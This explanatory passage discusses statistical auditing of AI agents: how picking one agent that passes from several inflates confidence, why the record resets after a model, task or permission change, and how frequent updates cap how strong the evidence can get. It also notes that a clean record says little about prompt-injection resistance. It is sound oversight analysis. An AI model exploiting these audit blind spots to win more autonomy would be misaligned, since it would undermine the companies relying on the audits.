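Audits can still mislead a company that tests several agents and chooses one that passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks in a row. If a company audits ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company should therefore re-audit any agent that passes before giving it more freedom.

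When an agent gets a new model, its audit record starts over, because the audit measured the old model. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but still make some that the old one never did. The record also starts over when the agent gets a new task, since a good record on small refunds is weak evidence of how it will negotiate a contract. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or permissions can also require a new record. A clean record from a period without attacks doesn't show how the agent would respond to a prompt injection.

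This is a serious limitation when models change often. If a company audits 100 actions a week and its supplier replaces the model every nine weeks, the company will never have more than 900 audits of the same model. Even if all 900 are clean, the bound can't fall below about 0.33%.

The company could reuse some of its earlier work by running the new model on recorded tasks in a sandbox and comparing the results with the audited ones. This would reveal some new mistakes before they did harm, but not those that arise only in new situations. The company also has to know when the model changes, so it needs a supplier that announces updates in advance or lets customers keep the old version while they test the new one.
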